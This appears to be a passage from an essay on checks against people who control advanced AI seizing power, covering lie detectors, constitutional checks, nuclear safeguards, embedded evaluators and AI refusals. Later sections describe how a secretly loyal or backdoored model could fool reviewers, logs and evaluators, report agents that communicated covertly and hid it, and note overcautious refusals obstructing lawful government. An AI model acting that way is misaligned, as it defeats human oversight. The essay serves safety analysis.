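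Widespread testing could also increase the share of leaders who deceive themselves, because they would pass while ordinary liars failed. Yudkowsky joked in 1998 that "Congressbeing Lawyer" would give way to "Congressbeing Fanatic, Congressbeing Rationalizer, and Congressbeing Idiot". Hanson feared that people would avoid or even violently suppress critics who pointed out that their sincere beliefs were self-serving, since listening might make them fail the test. Yudkowsky wanted somebody to invent an "unrationalization" device first, to show people when they were fooling themselves, but nobody has explained how to build one.

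Finally, the executive might control the test. If his company made the detector, he could have its engineers add a secret exemption for him, like Armstrong's in the novel. Such a flaw would be more dangerous if everyone believed the detector was perfect, because people would disregard other evidence against anyone who passed. Testing the executive on machines built by several competing groups would make a secret exemption harder to arrange.

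### A detector for everyone except the leader

Yudkowsky's greatest fear was that governments would test their citizens but never take the tests themselves. The science-fiction writer David Brin has long worried about such one-sided surveillance. In *The Transparent Society*, he argues that the biggest threat to freedom is surveillance by too few people, not too many. He recommends "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens can also watch those in power.

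Brin (2015), in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement*, thought genuine lie detectors might help governments enforce every law. He did not think this had to lead to tyranny, as long as citizens could also watch the people in power. He doubted that banning the powerful from snooping would be enough, because such a law restrains only leaders who are already accountable. One reader objected that watching the boss does not help employees who cannot challenge his decisions. Another replied that a labour union could challenge them. Both have a point, because finding out that a leader is lying helps only people who can do something about it.

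Inside an AI company, testing only the staff would catch engineers who had planted backdoors or were working for a foreign government. This would be valuable if the directors could still dismiss the chief executive. But if nobody could remove him, he could use the detector to purge staff who might report him or refuse his orders. A perfect detector would find all of these people, whereas the polygraph makes so many mistakes that it would miss some of them.

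A detector used only on subordinates is therefore worse than no detector when the leader is the main danger and the subordinates are the main check on him. An outside body that had to approve every question could reduce the danger. Finnveden similarly asks whether surveillance in general could be designed to let citizens verify that it collects only what the government claims.

### Why would leaders agree to a test?

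Competition might persuade some candidates to take the test. Suppose five people want to run an AI project, and one volunteers to answer a published question about secret loyalties in its AI systems. If she passes, the board will wonder why the other four have not volunteered. Each honest candidate then has a reason to take the test, and each one who passes makes the rest look worse, until refusing is almost as damaging as failing.

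This would not work if the government had banned voluntary tests, or if all five candidates agreed to refuse. Yudkowsky suggested getting around a ban by testing people abroad and broadcasting the results. The questions would also have to be narrow, because an honest candidate might refuse a general interrogation to hide an affair, and the board could not distinguish her from someone hiding a plot.

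Forcing leaders to take a test may also conflict with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Harris considered this protection a relic and noted that courts already let the police take blood samples. A writer in Reason thought it seemed wrong to treat guilty knowledge in someone's brain like a fingerprint. Making the test a condition of the job would avoid some of this difficulty, because a candidate could decline the job.

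Heads of state already in office are harder to persuade, but they might agree if they wanted something in return. Two rival presidents could answer the same questions at the same time, each on a machine that both countries had inspected. Both would have a reason to agree as long as they feared each other. If one country was about to gain a decisive advantage, its president would have much less to fear and might refuse. The two countries would therefore need to begin the tests while they were still fairly evenly matched.

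## What can reduce the need to trust the controllers?

Even a perfect lie detector would pass people who fool themselves or change their minds later. People who write constitutions have long tried instead to arrange power so that less depends on the character of whoever holds it. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a government to assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his own interest. Without that precaution, he wrote, people must rely on the goodwill of their rulers, which is no security at all.

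Hume found it strange that the maxim that everyone should be supposed a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact". He thought this was because people behave worse in groups. Fear of dishonour restrains someone acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. The executives of an AI company could give one another the same approval if they all agreed that beating a rival justified taking more power.

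Hume proposed dividing power among bodies with different interests, so that each would serve the public by pursuing its own. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed Hume's maxim, and James Madison explained how the US Constitution would apply the idea in Federalist 51 (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. He considered elections the main control on rulers but wanted extra precautions. Each branch would have the means to resist the others, and its members would have a selfish reason to do so. A senator who wants to keep his own influence will oppose a president who tries to take it, even if neither cares about the constitution.

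Both writers still saw a need for good character. Madison argued in Federalist 57 that a constitution should first provide wise and virtuous rulers and then precautions to keep them virtuous. Hume admitted that the House of Commons could have taken all power in Britain by refusing the king money. He thought it held back because the king could offer its members well-paid posts and had the support of the honest ones.

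Hume also saw that the approach works less well when a single person holds an office. One large assembly is about as able and virtuous as another, but kings vary, so the right amount of power for one king may be too much for the next. AI companies have the same problem with their chief executives.

### Can rules made for knaves weaken good motives?

The economist Samuel Bowles objects that treating people as knaves can make them behave worse. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), he collected evidence that penalties and controls sometimes weaken people's existing motives for behaving well.

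His best-known example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. In December 2001, Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days. The number of sick days firefighters claimed rose from 6,432 the year before to 13,431 the year after.

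Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested distrust more directly in 2006. One player had 120 points and could give some to a second player, who received two points for each one given. The second player could leave the choice to the first or force them to give at least 10. The first player gave about 23 points on average when trusted and 17.5 when forced. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with several groups and also found that control annoyed people, but the resulting loss was usually too small to outweigh the gain from control.

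The experiment also shows why control may still be right for dangerous technology. The minimum lowered the average gift but ensured that everyone gave something. Unlike an employer who wants hard work, someone guarding against a seizure of power cares about the worst case rather than the average. Bowles's objection matters more for the staff who are supposed to notice and report abuses, because they do this largely by choice. If a company treats its safety researchers as suspects, they may stop volunteering information.

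### How the United States guards its nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest existing case of a technology that a few people could use to do enormous harm. The United States screens the people who handle them, but also assumes that screening will sometimes fail.

The Defense Department has screened people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program since the 1960s. Before approving someone for this work, an official reviews their security investigation, medical history and service record, and interviews them. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues must report signs of trouble such as heavy drinking or debt, and the official can suspend the person or remove them permanently.

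Officials later remove many of the people who pass the first check. In the late 1970s the programme covered between 110,000 and 120,000 people, and about 5,000 were permanently removed each year, according to figures the physician Herbert Abrams published in 1991. Drug abuse was one of the main reasons. Few of these people would have tried to misuse a weapon, and the figures do not show how many dangerous people stayed.

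The second layer is the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile bunker, two officers must turn separate keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another bunker normally has to do the same before the missiles launch.

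Coded locks, called permissive action links, are a third layer. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code that a higher headquarters holds, so even a crew whose members all agreed to misuse one would need outside help.

Screening is more useful when combined with other safeguards, such as requiring several people to act together. Suppose 1 officer in 100 would take part in an unauthorised launch. If a launch needs four officers and each decides independently, the chance that all four would take part is 1 in 100 million. Screening that halved the share to 1 in 200 would make that chance 16 times smaller.

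Officers who work together are not independent, however. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on tests about their launch duties. It took more than 90 of them, about half of the base's launch officers, off duty. All of them had passed the screening, and many had covered for colleagues they were supposed to watch.

Almost none of these safeguards apply to the president. He can order a launch on his own authority, and the Personnel Reliability Program does not cover him. Other people confirm that the order came from him, but nobody has to agree with it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

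The American system therefore guards far better against a rogue officer than against a rogue president. An AI company that copied it would be well protected from a rogue engineer but not from a rogue chief executive.

### Dividing control of an AI system

One of the main worries in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups was that a few people would have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They proposed giving several institutions access, so that a legislature or an oversight body could use AI to examine what a president or company was doing. This resembles Madison's plan, because each institution would have both the means and a reason to resist the others.

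Inside a company, a two-person rule could apply to a short list of dangerous acts. These might include retraining a model, copying it to other computers, switching off its safeguards or moving a large share of the company's computing power to a secret project. The two people would need different bosses, because a chief executive who oversees both can order them to agree.

The company would also need records that its leaders cannot alter. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends access controls and tamper-proof logs to protect AI systems from secret changes. Such a log can give each entry a short code, calculated from its own text and the code of the entry before it. If anyone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An outside body that regularly receives the latest code can then detect the change, even if the chief executive controls all the company's computers.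 But the chief executive could still run a model on machines that keep no log, so the outside body would also have to know where all the company's chips are and what they are doing.

### Staff who speak up

People still have to read the logs and be free to report what they find. Since January 2026, a California law has barred the large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. The law defines those risks mainly as large-scale deaths, injuries or damage from weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. An engineer who learned that the chief executive was making a model loyal to himself might not be sure whether the law protected her.

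A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to protect people who raise safety concerns. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets.

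OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the company did the investigation itself and has not published the evidence. Employees who want to talk to an evaluator now have to guess what OpenAI would consider a breach. It would help if the company published a list of what staff may tell evaluators and let an outside body settle disputes.

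### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they therefore miss a company's internal use of a model, which often begins long before anyone else sees it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

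The companies and the evaluators then argued about who would decide what to publish. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor, but judging how dangerous a model is may require the same information.

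Anthropic has so far gone further. On October 15 it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had offices, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

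On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks, and it says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce may report what it asked for and did not get.

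Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's account of its access supports this conclusion, though OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

Two of the terms matter especially for abuse of power. First, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a leader planning to seize power would probably use such a model. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management would at least see them. Second, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

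The evaluators are also mostly looking for dangers other than a dishonest leader. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. A model that did whatever the chief executive asked could pass, because it would not be working against its developer. To catch a dishonest leader, evaluators would have to examine who gave the models instructions, who approved their training and what the company's computers were used for.

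### AI systems that refuse to help

Forethought also proposed training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the people who run the company that built them. Their refusals would partly replace those of soldiers and officials. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the published guidelines for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution does not cover some of the company's specialised models.

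An AI model's refusals depend on whoever trains it, because that person can also train it to stop refusing. Companies sometimes keep internal versions that comply with almost any request, for their researchers to use in testing. A leader who could use one of these versions alone would meet almost no refusals. Forethought wanted strict limits on access to them.

Some requests would be hard to judge even for an honest system. A president who asks for a plan to put troops in the capital may be responding to a riot or preparing a coup. He could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, such as a list of road closures and a schedule for replacing officers. A model that refused too readily could obstruct a lawful government, and the company that wrote its rules would gain power over elected officials. The rules should therefore be public and cover clear cases, such as an order to stop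 a legislature from meeting.

### Why a secretly loyal AI would defeat these checks

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it works for one person's interests while hiding this from everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. A secretly loyal model would look for opportunities to help that person without needing such a signal, and would behave normally when it detected a possible test.

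Such a model could get past each of the checks. If engineers rely on it to review changes to the company's software, it could get two honest people to sign off on a harmful change by describing it as harmless. A log might record everything accurately, but nobody would notice the problem if the same model summarised the log for them. The model would pass evaluators' tests because it would refuse to help anyone else seize power. There might be no whistleblower if only AI systems had helped the chief executive plant the loyalty.

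Using more copies of the model would not help, because they would all have the same loyalty, whereas human guards differ in theirs. If the company also used the model to train its successor, the successor could inherit that loyalty, which might persist after the person who planted it had left.

Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf in this way, but that this could soon change. Their assessment of current models is less reassuring after the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without permission and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ. The agents weren't secretly loyal to anyone, but a secretly loyal system would need similar skills.

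The best time to stop a secret loyalty is before or during training, while the people involved still have to hide what they are doing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where all the training data came from, inspecting the finished model's inner workings as well as its behaviour, and monitoring it live in case the other measures fail. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped. Training data are hard to check because a small amount can corrupt a model. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A company could also have one AI system review another built by a different company, since the same person is less likely to have corrupted both.

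### Who chooses the overseers?

Checks on leaders still require trusting somebody. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying for the work. An evaluator that hopes to sell a company more services has a reason to judge it leniently.

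But overseers can be flawed, as long as their interests differ from the leader's and they could stop him. Suppose, as before, that a controller has a 20 percent chance of being untrustworthy, and that two overseers each fail to stop an untrustworthy controller half the time. If they fail independently, the risk of an abuse that nobody stops is 5 percent, slightly lower than the 6 percent risk for a candidate who has passed the polygraph. With both the polygraph and the overseers, the risk is about 1.4 percent. But if the controller picks overseers who each fail 90 percent of the time, the risk without a polygraph is about 16 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent risk with no overseers.

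These figures assume that the overseers can cut off the controller's access while he is still unable to resist, not just publish a report.

### Checks that leaders can remove, and what checks cost

People with the authority to remove a check can do so as easily as they can waive a polygraph. Anthropic removed its own promise to pause, no law stops Anthropic or OpenAI from dismissing its evaluators, and the White House accord both companies signed in September is voluntary. Courts are harder to remove. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and OpenAI cannot end that case by changing its policy.

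Checks have one advantage over good character, because other people can usually see when a check disappears. A chief executive could change his mind about democracy without anyone knowing, but people would notice if METR's staff had to leave Anthropic's offices. Directors, legislators and employees would then have some warning, which would be useful provided they had agreed beforehand how to respond.

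People sometimes quietly weaken a check because it slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set its missile launch code to eight zeros so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is also meant to avoid delay, since an enemy missile could arrive within half an hour and a vote might take too long.

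Few decisions at AI companies are too urgent to wait for outside approval, even though the companies say they have to move fast. If an outside body took a week to approve each major training run, a company three months ahead of its rivals would still be ahead. The delay would matter more to companies that were almost level, which is a reason to impose the same rule on all of them.

A two-person rule would be much harder to apply to everything an AI system does. Thousands of agents can act every few seconds, and no company could pay enough people to approve each step. Companies will probably require human approval only for the most dangerous actions and leave the rest to AI monitors, which they would also have to check for secret loyalties.
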